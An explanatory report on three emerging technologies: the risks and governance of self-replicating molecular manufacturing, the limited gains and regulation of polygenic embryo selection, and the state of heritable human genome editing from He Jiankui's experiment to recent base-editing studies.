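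Wind speed and a shortage of sulphur would slow the replicators. Wind travels at about ten metres a second, so replicators from a single site would need several weeks to reach the whole planet, though an attacker could release them at thousands of sites. Living tissue contains little sulphur, and waiting for enough could make each copying cycle up to 41 times longer in the designs that Freitas examined. A different design might need less sulphur.

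Heat is a stricter limit. At 100 million joules per kilogram, replicators that completed their last doubling in about twelve days would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water and spoil their own food supply. Replicators that kept the warming to about 4°C, which Freitas took as the threshold for immediate detection, would need about 20 months, which would give defenders time to act.

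This conclusion depends heavily on the energy estimate. By Freitas's figures, machines that wasted a thousandth as much energy could complete the last doubling in about 14 hours with the same warming. He knew of no design that efficient, and expected machines able to digest every kind of living matter to be especially wasteful. His conclusion also assumes somebody is watching. He recommended constant infrared surveillance by satellite, research on defences and an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that could forage for themselves.

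Freitas found deliberate attacks harder to deal with. An attacker's machines could multiply unnoticed, then stop copying and start destroying. To show how much surveillance an early warning might take, he imagined 10²¹ robots examining every non-bacterial cell on Earth about once a year. Together they would fill only about 1,000 cubic metres, but they would pass through every plant, animal and person. This would probably not have reassured Joy, who feared that a defensive shield might attack what it was meant to protect.

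Drexler had meanwhile changed his mind about accidents. *Unbounding the Future* compares a replicator built for industry to a car. It would run on special chemicals and could no more live in the wild than a car could refuel itself from tree sap. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Phoenix and Drexler went further and argued that useful factories need no free-living replicators. Machine tools fixed in place can make the parts for more machine tools, as in the doubling example, and the process stops when people stop supplying chemicals and power. Governments could therefore ban dangerous replicators without giving up the factories. The paper concluded that weapons would be easier to build than grey goo and more likely to attract funding, so military competition deserved more attention.

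Drexler (2004), who had done more than anyone to start the talk of runaway machines, complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that this talk had diverted attention from strategic competition.

### What specialists fear most

Most specialists now rank grey goo well below other dangers. Drexler and Phoenix both told Open Philanthropy that other threats were more likely and would come sooner, though Phoenix thought someone would probably try to make grey goo eventually. Umbrello and Baum leave it out of their main assessment because few people want to destroy all life, and those who do would probably lack the skill. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix begin their list of dangers with a fast arms race that leads to global war, followed by economic disruption and worldwide oppressive government.

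Opinions differ more about the danger from small groups. In 1991 Drexler and his co-authors did not consider terrorism an immediate concern, because nerve gas was easier to make and no terrorist had credibly threatened a city with it. Four years later the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Umbrello and Baum worry more about terrorists and rogue states than about an arms race between major powers.

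### Adding up the sectors

Umbrello and Baum wrote the total value of molecular manufacturing as a sum, V = G + ε + M + Σ + A + S + X. The terms stand for general wealth, the environment, military affairs, other surveillance, artificial intelligence, space travel and everything else. They did not assign numbers to the terms, but judged whether each was likely to be positive or negative and roughly how large it was.

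| Sector | Main benefit | Main harm | Umbrello and Baum's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| General wealth | Cheap goods and medicine | Lost jobs, greater inequality | Modest to moderate benefit |
| Environment | Clean energy, removal of carbon dioxide | Easier mining and deforestation | Very large benefit |
| Military affairs | Precise weapons that could replace nuclear ones | Powerful arsenals for rogue actors | Uncertain, perhaps a benefit |
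| Other surveillance | Catching terrorists, recording abuses by police | Oppression by governments | Unclear |
| Artificial intelligence | Detecting risky AI projects | Faster computers, less time to make AI safe | Harm, possibly large |
| Space travel | Lighter and cheaper spacecraft | None identified | Large benefit, but not urgent |

They then set aside wealth as a smaller factor, space travel as less urgent and surveillance as too ambiguous. This leaves two large benefits, environmental protection and nuclear disarmament, against two large harms, violence by rogue actors and a faster takeoff of AI. They lean towards a net benefit because climate change is a well-established danger that the technology might largely remove. The other three effects are more speculative and depend more on politics or software than on manufacturing.

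Umbrello and Baum call this inconclusive. Nobody has measured the four risks well enough to compare them, and if either harm proved much larger than assumed, the total would turn negative. Their equation also omits connections between the sectors, although a war fought with the new weapons could wipe out the gains in all the others.

Some of their reasoning is also out of date. Cheap solar panels have delivered part of the environmental benefit. The harm listed under AI depends on molecular manufacturing coming first and speeding up computers. If superintelligence comes first and designs the factories, most of that harm disappears, and so does the hope of using new sensors to catch reckless AI projects. The argument about disarmament was doubtful from the start. Precise conventional weapons might let a country give up its nuclear ones, but if they could also destroy a rival's missiles in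 their silos, the rival would have a reason to build more missiles.

### Bans, guidelines and locked factories

*Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) recounts that the ETC Group, a technology watchdog, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle reply that attempts to block molecular nanotechnology would fail and would mainly slow the responsible groups working on defences. Jacobstein similarly argues that a 99.99% effective ban would leave development to the 0.01% who evaded it.

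His argument assumes that the 0.01% could finish the work alone. They might manage it at a late stage, once the knowledge has spread and the tools are cheap, but it is much less likely now, because CBN depends on specially made molecules, instruments cooled nearly to absolute zero and government money.

The Foresight Institute preferred voluntary rules. A dozen people, including Drexler and Merkle, met in Monterey, California, in February 1999 to draft them. They used as a model the guidelines that American biologists accepted for recombinant DNA in the 1970s. The rules advise against replicators that could evolve or feed on living things. They recommend built-in safeguards, such as a machine that stores no instructions and must receive them in encrypted form, or one that needs a substance not found in nature. Joy contributed the suggestion that developers be required to carry insurance.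 In the 2006 version, researchers, companies and governments are asked to score their own compliance from 0 to 5.

Such rules are suited to preventing accidents. A machine that needs an artificial nutrient cannot replicate out of control, and an honest laboratory loses little by designing it that way. But the rules would not stop someone who wanted a weapon, and Jacobstein concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get round most of them. The biologists' guidelines were also partly enforceable, because the US National Institutes of Health could withdraw money from institutions that broke them. No funder has that power over molecular manufacturing.

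*Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) proposes restricting the factories themselves. Each would be fairly large, self-contained and centrally controlled, which would make it safe enough for wide use. *Unbounding the Future* contains a similar plan that allows research. Inventors would test new devices, even dangerous ones, in sealed laboratories a few thousandths of a millimetre across, behind walls a centimetre thick, and only information could leave. Public factories could make a device once it had passed inspection.

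The plan would give people less reason to want an illegal factory, because they could buy cheap legal goods. In *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Phoenix listed a black market in factories among the risks. But inspectors would have to decide which products were safe, and a buyer could assemble a weapon from harmless motors, sensors and batteries. The sealed laboratory has a worse flaw, because a tested weapon design is information and could leak out. Someone with a locked factory couldn't use the design, but it would be very valuable to anyone with an unlocked one.

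### One programme for the world

Phoenix and Treder concluded that control had to be international, and in October 2003 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) set out their call for a global administration. "We don't need it today," Treder said, but it would take time to create and the technology might arrive first. At the time, Phoenix thought molecular manufacturing might be only ten years away, which proved wrong. Treder admitted in KurzweilAI's *CRN Calls for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) that the system would be extremely difficult to design and even harder to put into practice.

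A single programme is attractive because countries working on the same factory are not racing one another. The United States proposed something comparable for atomic energy after the Second World War. Timing is one obstacle. The leader has the most to lose by sharing, so countries would find it easiest to join before any of them was clearly ahead. But *Unbounding the Future* predicts that governments will not agree on broad regulation until the technology exists and people see its results, and by then one country will probably be ahead.

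A world authority in charge of every factory would also be a monopoly. Treder wrote in 2006 that no nation, bloc or corporation should have sole control of the technology, but such an authority would have more power than any of them. Umbrello and Baum count an oppressive world government among the worst possible outcomes. They also report the economist Bryan Caplan's view that hostile groups are unlikely to establish such a government while enough others have the technology and can resist. Spreading the factories widely would therefore protect against tyranny, but it would also give more people the chance to misuse them.

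### The second factory

Drexler and his co-authors advise assuming that someone will eventually escape regulation and build new weapons. The second factory would be easier to build than the first because its builders would know it was possible. They might also hire people who had built one or buy useful parts from approved factories. If an AI had designed the first factory, anyone with a comparable AI could use it to design another.

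A small group in hiding would have little energy to run its factory. On one megawatt it could make less than a tonne a day, while a large country could make many thousands of tonnes. The authorities would easily outproduce the group, but they would be vulnerable if it made something so destructive that a few kilograms were enough for an attack, because extra production afterwards might come too late. Freitas similarly concluded that once replicators began their destruction, preparation would be the only advantage to remain fully effective.

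A major power that built its own unrestricted factory could produce on the same scale as everyone else, because it would have the power stations to support it. The authorities could attack the factory, accept a rival or offer the country a share in their own programme. An attack would have to come within days, before the factories multiplied, and fear of an attack would encourage the next country to build in secret. Drexler and his co-authors recommended joint research programmes in which countries inspect one another's work. These programmes would have to start well before anyone had a factory, while countries still had little to hide.

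They did not expect regulation to hold for ever, and wrote that its main purpose was to buy time to build defences. They thought this might take several decades, or a few years with help from smart machines. Those defences have hardly advanced beyond calculations like Freitas's, and developing them would also require much of the knowledge needed to build the weapons.

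## Choosing embryos by their genes: enhancement already on sale

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already pay a company to rank their embryos by predicted health, height or intelligence. Genomic Prediction, an American company, began selling such rankings in 2019 and in 2021 announced the first baby chosen this way. The service does not change the embryos' DNA, so how much it can achieve depends on how much a couple's embryos differ genetically and how well those differences can be used to predict traits.

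### How a polygenic score works

Cystic fibrosis comes from faults in a single gene, and clinics have tested embryos for such faults for decades. Intelligence, height and most common diseases depend on thousands of genetic variants (places where people's DNA commonly differs), nearly all with tiny effects. To find the variants linked to height, for example, researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people whose height they know. For each variant, they estimate a weight, which is the average difference in the trait associated with carrying one more copy. A person's polygenic score is the sum of these weights, each multiplied by the number of copies the person carries (zero, one or two).

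The usual measure of a score's accuracy is r², the share of the variation among people that the score explains. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) tested a height score that explained 24% of the variation in one group of adults and an IQ score that explained 4% in another. The height score had the advantage of being based on data from about three times as many people.

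To score an embryo, the clinic grows it for five or six days and removes a few cells from the part that will become the placenta. A laboratory copies the tiny amount of DNA many times and reads it, and a computer adds up the weights. The clinic usually keeps the embryos frozen until the parents have seen the ranking and picked one.

### What the best of ten is worth

Each embryo receives a random half of each parent's DNA, so the scores of a couple's embryos vary around the average of the parents' scores. *PEStimate* (Klausner, Revital and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard model, in which half of the population's variance in scores is between families and half is among the children of one couple. Parents choosing among their embryos can use only the second half.

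If a trait has standard deviation σ and the score explains a share r² of its variance, the predicted values of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of σ√(r²/2). The highest of n embryos will on average lead the typical one by that amount times Eₙ, the expected maximum of n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

gain = Eₙ × σ × √(r²/2)

IQ has a standard deviation of 15, and E₁₀ is 1.54. With ten embryos and a score that explains 10% of the variance, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.05, or about 5 points.

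| Embryos | 5% explained | 10% explained | 20% explained | 50% explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 15.4 | 24.3 |

Choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain, because the best embryo so far gets harder to beat as more are added. Doubling the gain through better prediction requires a score that explains four times as much variance.

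### Why parents would get less

Karavani and colleagues simulated embryos by combining the genomes of real adults, then scored them for height and IQ using the best genetic weights then available. The top-scoring embryo of ten was predicted to exceed the average by about 3 IQ points or 3 centimetres. With five embryos, about as many usable ones as a typical IVF cycle yields, the gain fell to 2.5 points or centimetres. They also examined 28 large families with adult children. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reported that the child with the highest height score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family's average in five. The families had about ten children each, so a random pick would have found the tallest in perhaps three or four, which suggests that the score predicted height, but only weakly.

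Scores can also look more accurate for choosing embryos than they are. Suppose a variant is common in a region with good schools. People who carry it will do better on tests, and researchers will give it a positive weight even if it does nothing in the brain. The weight helps to predict differences between strangers, but it is useless for comparing two embryos who would grow up in the same home. Researchers can correct for this by testing scores on brothers and sisters. If half of a score's 10% came from effects like this, the correct figure for the formula would be 5%, and the gain from ten embryos would fall from 5.2 points to 3.6.

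In The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev argues that there is a limit to how much embryo selection can raise IQ. He cites an estimate from a large sibling study that common variants directly explain 14% of the variation in IQ. If so, even a perfect score based on common variants would gain about 6 points from choosing among ten embryos. He notes that a person's result typically changes by 8 points when they retake an IQ test a month later. The limit he calculates may be somewhat low, because the short tests in large genetic databases measure intelligence poorly and rare variants also contribute.

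Many embryos never become babies, which reduces the gain further. If their first choice fails to implant, parents may have to use a lower-ranked embryo. Klausner and colleagues found that earlier forecasts had overestimated the benefit by ignoring such failures. If each of ten embryos has an even chance of leading to a birth, and at least one does, the expected gain falls from 5.2 points to 3.8. With five embryos, it is 2.2. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen modelled two real groups of IVF patients using the genetic scores available in 2016 and estimated a gain of less than one point.

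All these numbers are averages over many families. Karavani and colleagues considered an optimistic case in which the parents' traits and the score together accounted for every genetic influence, and selection raised the expected IQ of an average couple's child to 106. The child's actual IQ could still fall anywhere between 88 and 125, with about a one in four chance of being below 100.

### Shulman and Bostrom's projection

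In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had expected larger gains. They simulated ten million couples and found that the best of ten embryos would average 11.5 IQ points above a random one, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that reproduces their results. They assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. In the formula, that corresponds to a score that explains half the variation in IQ, which is most of the genetic influence that twin studies find.

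The optimistic and sceptical papers agree about the arithmetic, but Shulman and Bostrom asked what nearly complete knowledge of the genes would allow, while Karavani and colleagues asked what the scores available in 2019 could do. According to the blog post's forecast, researchers would identify the relevant genes within five to ten years. Ten years later, the scores are better but still explain far less than half of the variation. Shulman and Bostrom themselves forecast "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects from selection alone over 50 years.

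They thought eggs and sperm grown from stem cells could change this. Technicians would score a set of embryos, take stem cells from the best, turn those cells into eggs and sperm within about six months, and combine these to make new embryos. The cycle could then be repeated. If each round gained 5 points and nothing went wrong, ten rounds would gain 50 points in five years, without anyone being born in between. *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection* quotes an article by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who calls this "in vitro eugenics".

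A calculation like that is not very reliable. Selection uses up genetic variation, and the weights come from ordinary people, so nobody knows whether they would still hold for a genome unlike any that has existed. Many of the variants in a score are only markers that sit near the variants that affect the trait, and each round of reproduction separates some of these pairs. To avoid inbreeding, the process would need many donors, and the child would then be only distantly related to the couple raising it. Shulman and Bostrom expected this to deter parents.

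Even without repeated rounds of selection, laboratory-grown eggs could give a couple a hundred embryos instead of five, and the woman would avoid weeks of hormone injections and an operation to collect her eggs. Biologists have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but no one has reported a human birth from such an egg.

### Why the disease figures look better

A company that offers 3 extra IQ points may also offer to cut the risk of a disease by 40%, using scores of similar quality. Gusev uses obesity to explain how a small change in a trait can appear as a large cut in risk. Selecting the best of ten embryos with a realistic score lowers the future adult's body mass index by about one point. If a doctor calls anyone above 40 obese and everyone else healthy, that one point removes nearly 45% of cases, because most cases are just above 40. But someone at 40 has almost the same health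 problems as someone at 41. A person either has cancer or does not, so moving below the threshold for cancer means avoiding the disease. Schizophrenia may lie somewhere between, in which case selection might make the illness milder more often than it prevents it.

Relative reductions also don't show how rare many diseases are. Klausner and colleagues calculated the absolute risks for several couples. When one parent has schizophrenia, choosing the lowest-risk embryo from an average of four cuts the child's risk from 7.95% to 6.43%, so about 66 such couples would have to use the test to prevent one case. A couple with a diabetic child and high risk scores themselves could halve the next child's risk of type 1 diabetes, from 4.45% to 2.24%. A third couple, who avoid only embryos in the top tenth of risk for heart disease, would lower the child's risk slightly, from 8.3% to 7.9%.

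Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, tested a breast cancer score on 184 Chinese women from families in which one sister had the disease and another did not. Given one woman with cancer and one without, the score ranked them correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then applied it to 1,722 embryos whose parents had come to the clinic to avoid an inherited disorder. Choosing by score instead of by appearance under the microscope lowered the chosen embryo's risk ranking by an average of 12 places out of 100. Only 55% of the cycles had three or more embryos fit to transfer, even though these patients had unusually good prospects.

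The oldest selected children are still in primary school, so nobody has followed any of them to the ages at which they would develop diabetes or breast cancer. Tests on adult siblings are the best available substitute, and they support a small effect. Embryos from the same parents differ genetically just as siblings do, so it would be surprising if the scores failed completely in embryos.

### Four companies and their claims

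Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* surveyed the American market in 2025. Its writer has used two of the companies' products on his own embryos, and he began the article because one of them, Herasight, asked him to cover its research. D'Agostino's *Optimized Offspring* (2026) gives more recent prices for two of the others.

| Company | What it predicts | Reported price | Claimed IQ gain |
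|---|---|---|---|
| Genomic Prediction | Disease | $3,250 for five embryos | None offered |
| Orchid | Disease, including new mutations | $2,500 per embryo | None offered |
| Nucleus | Disease, IQ, height, eye colour and more | $9,249 in 2025; about $40,000 in 2026 with IVF included | About 1 point |
| Herasight | Disease, IQ, height, body mass index | $53,250 in 2025 | 5 to 6 points from five embryos, 9 from twenty |

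Except in Nucleus's package, the parents also pay for IVF, at $15,000 or more a cycle.

The two IQ claims differ by a factor of five or six. Under the formula, Herasight's figure requires a score that explains roughly a fifth of the variation in IQ through direct effects, which is above Gusev's ceiling. If each of the five embryos had only a 50% chance of resulting in a birth, a 5.9-point lead would shrink to about 3.3 points. At its launch, Herasight published sibling tests of its disease scores and reported that 16 of the 17 lost no significant accuracy within families. It promised more information on its trait scores.

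The companies also dispute one another's disease scores. Genomic Prediction's advertised risk reductions come from comparisons between unrelated people, and Astral Codex Ten estimated that parents should discount them by 20 or 25%. Herasight accused Orchid of including age in its Alzheimer's score, which improves the apparent accuracy but cannot help anyone choose between embryos. Its harshest criticism was of Nucleus, which implied that its 12-variant score for attention deficit disorder explained 3 to 6% of the variation. The leading published score used 2.3 million variants and explained about 1%. Nucleus replied that it validated its models internally and would publish the results. Customers have little way of judging these disputes, and a child's later health would not settle them, because a single outcome is almost no evidence about a small change in probability.

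### The case for selling it

A couple already using IVF must choose an embryo, traditionally the one that looks healthiest under a microscope. Adding a genetic score costs a few thousand dollars and carries none of the risks of altering DNA. Astral Codex Ten calculates that avoiding one case of type 2 diabetes would cost about $27,000 if Genomic Prediction's claim of a 12-percentage-point reduction in absolute risk were correct. If the reduction were a quarter smaller, the cost would be $36,000, still much less than many people would pay to avoid decades of the disease. Parents with schizophrenia or Crohn's disease in the family have a better reason than most to use a score. Martschenko and Trejo want strict regulation, but even they find it hard to object in such cases in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* (2026).

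The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that the method was unproven and that clinics should not use it for now. Its members would be the ones advising a couple to discard their best-looking embryo because of a small difference in score. For a couple with two embryos, the test might add only anxiety. But the method will remain unproven for decades if proof requires following the children into old age, and the sibling tests already give families at high risk some reason to use it.

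Selecting for one trait may also select for others, because the same variant can affect several parts of the body. For example, higher genetic scores for education and IQ go with a slightly higher risk of anorexia. Astral Codex Ten replies that few parents would regret having a naturally clever child because of this risk, and that most known links between diseases are helpful, so selecting against one tends to lower the risk of others. That seems right for a single choice among five embryos, any of which the couple might have had anyway. It would not be reassuring about ten rounds of selection in a laboratory, where a small unwanted effect could grow each time.

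### Inequality and relative advantage

Martschenko and Trejo fear that differences in wealth will become biological. The genetic scores used to choose embryos are also less accurate for people without European ancestry. Herasight reports that a couple of European ancestry with five embryos can cut their child's risk of diabetes by 47%, compared with 29% for a couple of African ancestry.

Supporters answer that new products usually start expensive and become cheap, as mobile phones did. DNA sequencing has become cheap too, but the price of IVF has hardly fallen in 25 years. Israel pays for IVF, and other governments could do the same, perhaps saving on later medical care. Even if IVF were free, women would still have to take hormones and undergo surgery. About 2 or 3% of American babies come from IVF. If selection became normal among ambitious families, fertile women might feel obliged to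 go through IVF for their children's sake.

How far the groups could drift apart depends on whom the selected children marry. Suppose each generation of a family gains 4 IQ points by selection. If its members always marry people whose families have done the same, the lead reaches 20 points after five generations, which takes well over a century. If they always marry outsiders, each child inherits on average only half of the family's existing lead, and the total never passes 8. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made a similar point to D'Agostino, that selection would leave no lasting genetic mark unless the rich married only one another. They already do so to some extent, so the likely result is between these two cases. With today's scores, the gap would be smaller than the usual difference between two siblings for at least two generations. Repeated selection in the laboratory could produce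 a much larger gap within a few years.

Some of what parents would buy is worth having only if other people lack it. Stephen Hsu, a co-founder of Genomic Prediction, has spoken of a child with "a three times higher chance of getting admitted to MIT". MIT has a fixed number of places, so each child admitted this way displaces another. If all parents selected for height, they would all pay for the test and no child would stand out. Intelligence is different, because a cleverer population might cure more diseases and govern itself better, which could benefit everybody. But parents who want an advantage for their own child have that reason to buy whether or not the public gains, and they come under more pressure once their neighbours have bought.

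This is harm from ordinary use, and it has a precedent in reproduction. Under China's one-child policy, many parents individually chose to have sons, although the policy did not tell them to prefer boys, and the country now has over 30 million more men than women. Unlike the ultrasound scans that revealed a baby's sex, however, polygenic scores are unreliable and expensive.

### What the law can reach

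The United States has no rule about which traits parents may select for, and the medical society's verdict is only advice. Regulators can act against false advertising, but Martschenko and Trejo write that misleading claims have few consequences in practice and that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be.

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licenses every fertility clinic. A clinic may test embryos for abnormalities that could prevent a birth, or for a serious inherited condition when there is a particular risk of it, but it may not select them by polygenic score. Munday and Savulescu (2021), in *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction*, call this kind of law "disease-based" and find versions of it in France, Italy, Switzerland and Australia. Germany is stricter. Testing an embryo's genes before transfer is a crime there,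 punishable by up to a year in prison, unless the parents face a high risk of a serious hereditary disease or of stillbirth. An ethics committee must approve each case.

The British rules control the clinic, but most of the service happens elsewhere. Once a laboratory has read embryos' DNA for a permitted reason, the parents can ask for the data file and send it to an American company, which ranks the embryos. They can then ask their clinic to transfer a particular embryo without explaining why. In December 2025 the *Guardian* reported that British couples were using such a loophole to rank their embryos by IQ, height and health. Banning the foreign company would achieve little, because researchers publish many sets of weights and a competent programmer can apply them at home.

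Germany's law is harder to evade because it restricts the reading of the DNA, so in most cases couples have no file to send. As a result, they also lose information about their embryos that has nothing to do with enhancement. They can still have the whole treatment abroad. The bioethicist Henry Greely told D'Agostino that effective international regulation was "almost impossible".

Embryo selection still requires a clinic, whose doctors can lose their licences, and Greely thinks the roughly 500 American IVF clinics are the obvious place to regulate. A government could forbid clinics to use scores that have not passed a test on siblings, or require them to tell patients the absolute risk instead of the percentage reduction. These rules would deal with exaggerated claims but do less about unequal access or competition between parents, which would both get worse if the scores became accurate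 enough to pass the sibling test.

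## Editing the genes of future people

Selecting embryos can only give a child some combination of the genes its parents carry. Heritable genome editing, which makes changes that descendants can inherit, could give a child variants that neither parent has. Doctors already edit the DNA of some patients, including people with sickle cell disease, but those edits affect only certain tissues, such as blood or liver, and are not passed on to the patient's children. An edit to a newly fertilised egg can reach every cell of the body that develops from it, including the eggs or sperm.

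### He Jiankui's experiment

On 25 November 2018, He Jiankui, an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, whom he called Lulu and Nana. A third child from an edited embryo was born later.

He targeted CCR5, the gene for a protein on the surface of white blood cells that HIV usually needs to enter them. Some people inherit a version of the gene that lacks 32 DNA letters and makes no working protein. About 10% of people of European descent have one such copy, according to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*. People with two copies are highly resistant to HIV, although strains that enter cells by another route can still infect them.

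He Jiankui used CRISPR-Cas9, which combines an enzyme, Cas9, with a short guide molecule that leads it to a matching stretch of DNA. Cas9 then cuts both strands. When the cell rejoins the ends, it often drops or adds a few letters. This usually disables the gene, but the scientist can't choose which letters change.

*Gene-edited babies* (Wang and Yang, 2019) reviewed the data that He Jiankui presented at a summit in Hong Kong three days after the announcement. Lulu had one normal copy of CCR5 and one that lacked 15 letters. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so the second copy would make a protein missing five of its building blocks but otherwise intact. Because she also had a normal copy, she probably gained little protection. Both of Nana's copies had changed, but neither matched the natural 32-letter deletion, which He Jiankui had apparently never tried to reproduce. Studies of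 Europeans who carry that deletion therefore could not show what Nana's versions would do.

Embryos can also become mosaics, in which different cells carry different DNA. Of the 19 edited embryos that He Jiankui tested, 12 still contained unedited copies of the gene. He sampled only a few cells from each, and sequencing every cell of an embryo would destroy it.

The twins' father had HIV and their mother did not. Clinics can already help such couples have uninfected children by washing the sperm, and the girls could later avoid HIV as other people do. They hardly needed the protection, and the edited gene may have been useful to them. Mice without the gene are more vulnerable to several infections, and Xie, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *The potential risks of C-C chemokine receptor 5-edited babies in bone development*, warned of possible effects on the skeleton.

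### Punishment after the birth

Chinese regulations already forbade the experiment. He Jiankui worked largely in secret, and investigators later found that he had forged an ethics approval. They also found that other people had taken the volunteers' blood tests, because China did not allow HIV carriers to have fertility treatment. That ban helps explain why couples volunteered, but sperm washing abroad would have met their need without gene editing. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice.

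The prison sentence may have discouraged imitators. *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*, an article in Biopolitical Times from a group that campaigns against heritable editing, reported no further known births of gene-edited children by mid-2025. But a penalty deters only people who expect it, and He Jiankui had presented his work as an achievement. A scientist who wanted no credit could have kept the work secret, since nothing about the girls' appearance would have revealed the editing.

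The punishment did not help the children either. He Jiankui had promised years of health monitoring without explaining who would pay for it. In January 2026 he said all three were healthy, but nobody independent has ever evaluated them, Zimmer (2026) reported in the *New York Times*. Other scientists have therefore learned almost nothing about how the edits affected the children.

A rule that acts before pregnancy has to bind the people who collect the eggs and transfer the embryo, and both jobs normally require a licensed clinic. If a regulator had to approve each transfer directly, a forged letter from an ethics committee would be much less useful.

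### Changing one letter without cutting both strands

Cas9 is especially dangerous in embryos because embryos are bad at repairing a cut through both strands of DNA. In 2020 a team led by Dieter Egli, a geneticist at Columbia University, used it on embryos that had inherited a mutation causing blindness. The repair failed in about half of them, and some lost the whole chromosome that carried the gene.

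Base editing, which a Harvard group introduced in 2016, avoids cutting both strands of the DNA. A weakened Cas9 finds the target, and an enzyme attached to it chemically alters a single letter. The version that Egli's team used turns an A into a molecule that cells read as a G. It also nicks the opposite strand, which prompts the cell to rewrite that strand to match. Li, Liu and colleagues had already tried the technique on embryos that clinics had thrown away, as they reported in *Highly efficient and precise base editing in discarded human tripronuclear embryos* (2017).

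In June 2026, *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported the Columbia team's results. One edit disabled PCSK9, a gene that raises cholesterol. The other altered the HBG genes so that the body would keep making fetal haemoglobin, which eases sickle cell disease. The team injected the editor into fertilised eggs and later sequenced 77 cells from 13 embryos. Both copies of PCSK9 had changed in 61% of the cells, one copy in 23% and neither in 16%. The targeted chromosomes were intact in all 117 cells examined for breaks, whereas Cas9 aimed at the same sites often broke them.

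The embryos' development also depended on the form of the editor. Of the 25 embryos injected with the finished protein, 8 developed normally for several days, but all 19 injected with RNA instructions for making the protein stopped growing early, for reasons the team could not explain.

Mosaicism remained common, appearing in seven of the nine embryos the team checked for it. A fertilised egg has usually copied its chromosomes by the day after fertilisation, so the editor must change four copies of a gene instead of two and may miss some. Injecting the editor earlier might prevent this, but the team had too little data to tell. While mosaicism persists, testing an embryo before transfer can't guarantee which edits the fetus will carry, because the sampled cells come from the future placenta.

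How often the editor changed unintended sites depended on the guide. With the HBG guide, it changed 11 of 14 suspected sites, one of them almost as often as the intended target. With the PCSK9 guide, it made a detectable change at only one of 146 sites, in fewer than 1% of the DNA copies read. Choosing guides carefully should therefore prevent many errors, but some genes may have no good guide.

The journal version was less reassuring than the preprint's title. When *Nature* published the study in September, Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* reported that large deletions had occurred after all, though much less often than with Cas9. Egli said it was "currently not possible" to safely edit embryos to prevent disease.

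Even with more accurate editing tools, changing a gene to alter one trait could alter others. A perfectly accurate edit that disabled CCR5 would still take away whatever else the gene does for the immune system.

### What ten edits might achieve

A single edit would usually do little to prevent a common disease. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) calculated what would happen if doctors edited the ten most useful known variants for each of five diseases.

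Their model assigns each person a liability to a disease, which combines genetic and environmental influences and follows a bell curve across the population. People whose liability exceeds a threshold become ill. If 10% of people develop type 2 diabetes, the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the average. Edits that lowered a group's average liability by 1.6 standard deviations would leave about 0.2% of that group above the threshold. The last column of the table gives the shift in average liability that each projection implies.

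| Disease | Lifetime risk without editing | Projected risk after ten edits | Implied fall in liability (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | Under 0.6% | 0.9 |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% | 1.6 |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% | 0.3 |

Embryo selection cannot produce changes nearly this large. Visscher and colleagues cite an estimate that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to shift a trait by one standard deviation.

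Rare protective variants explain the largest reductions. If each copy of a variant lowers liability by *a*, and a share *p* of the gene copies in the population are protective, giving someone two protective copies lowers their liability by 2(1 − *p*)*a* on average. The gain is *a* when half of all copies are protective, and nearly twice that when only 2% are, because almost everyone then lacks the variant.

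But doctors know least about the other effects of rare variants, because few people have lived with two copies. The American national academies have recommended that any heritable editing introduce only variants that are naturally common. That rule would exclude many of the edits behind the most striking projections, and Jerabek and colleagues note that it would exclude both of their edits.

Visscher and colleagues also assumed that the variants in their lists cause the diseases, although many are probably only markers. If the two most important variants for coronary disease were only markers, the edited group's remaining risk would more than triple. The projections leave out harm to other traits and assume that the environment stays the same. A child edited today would reach the usual age for heart disease in about sixty years, and adults can already take drugs that block PCSK9.

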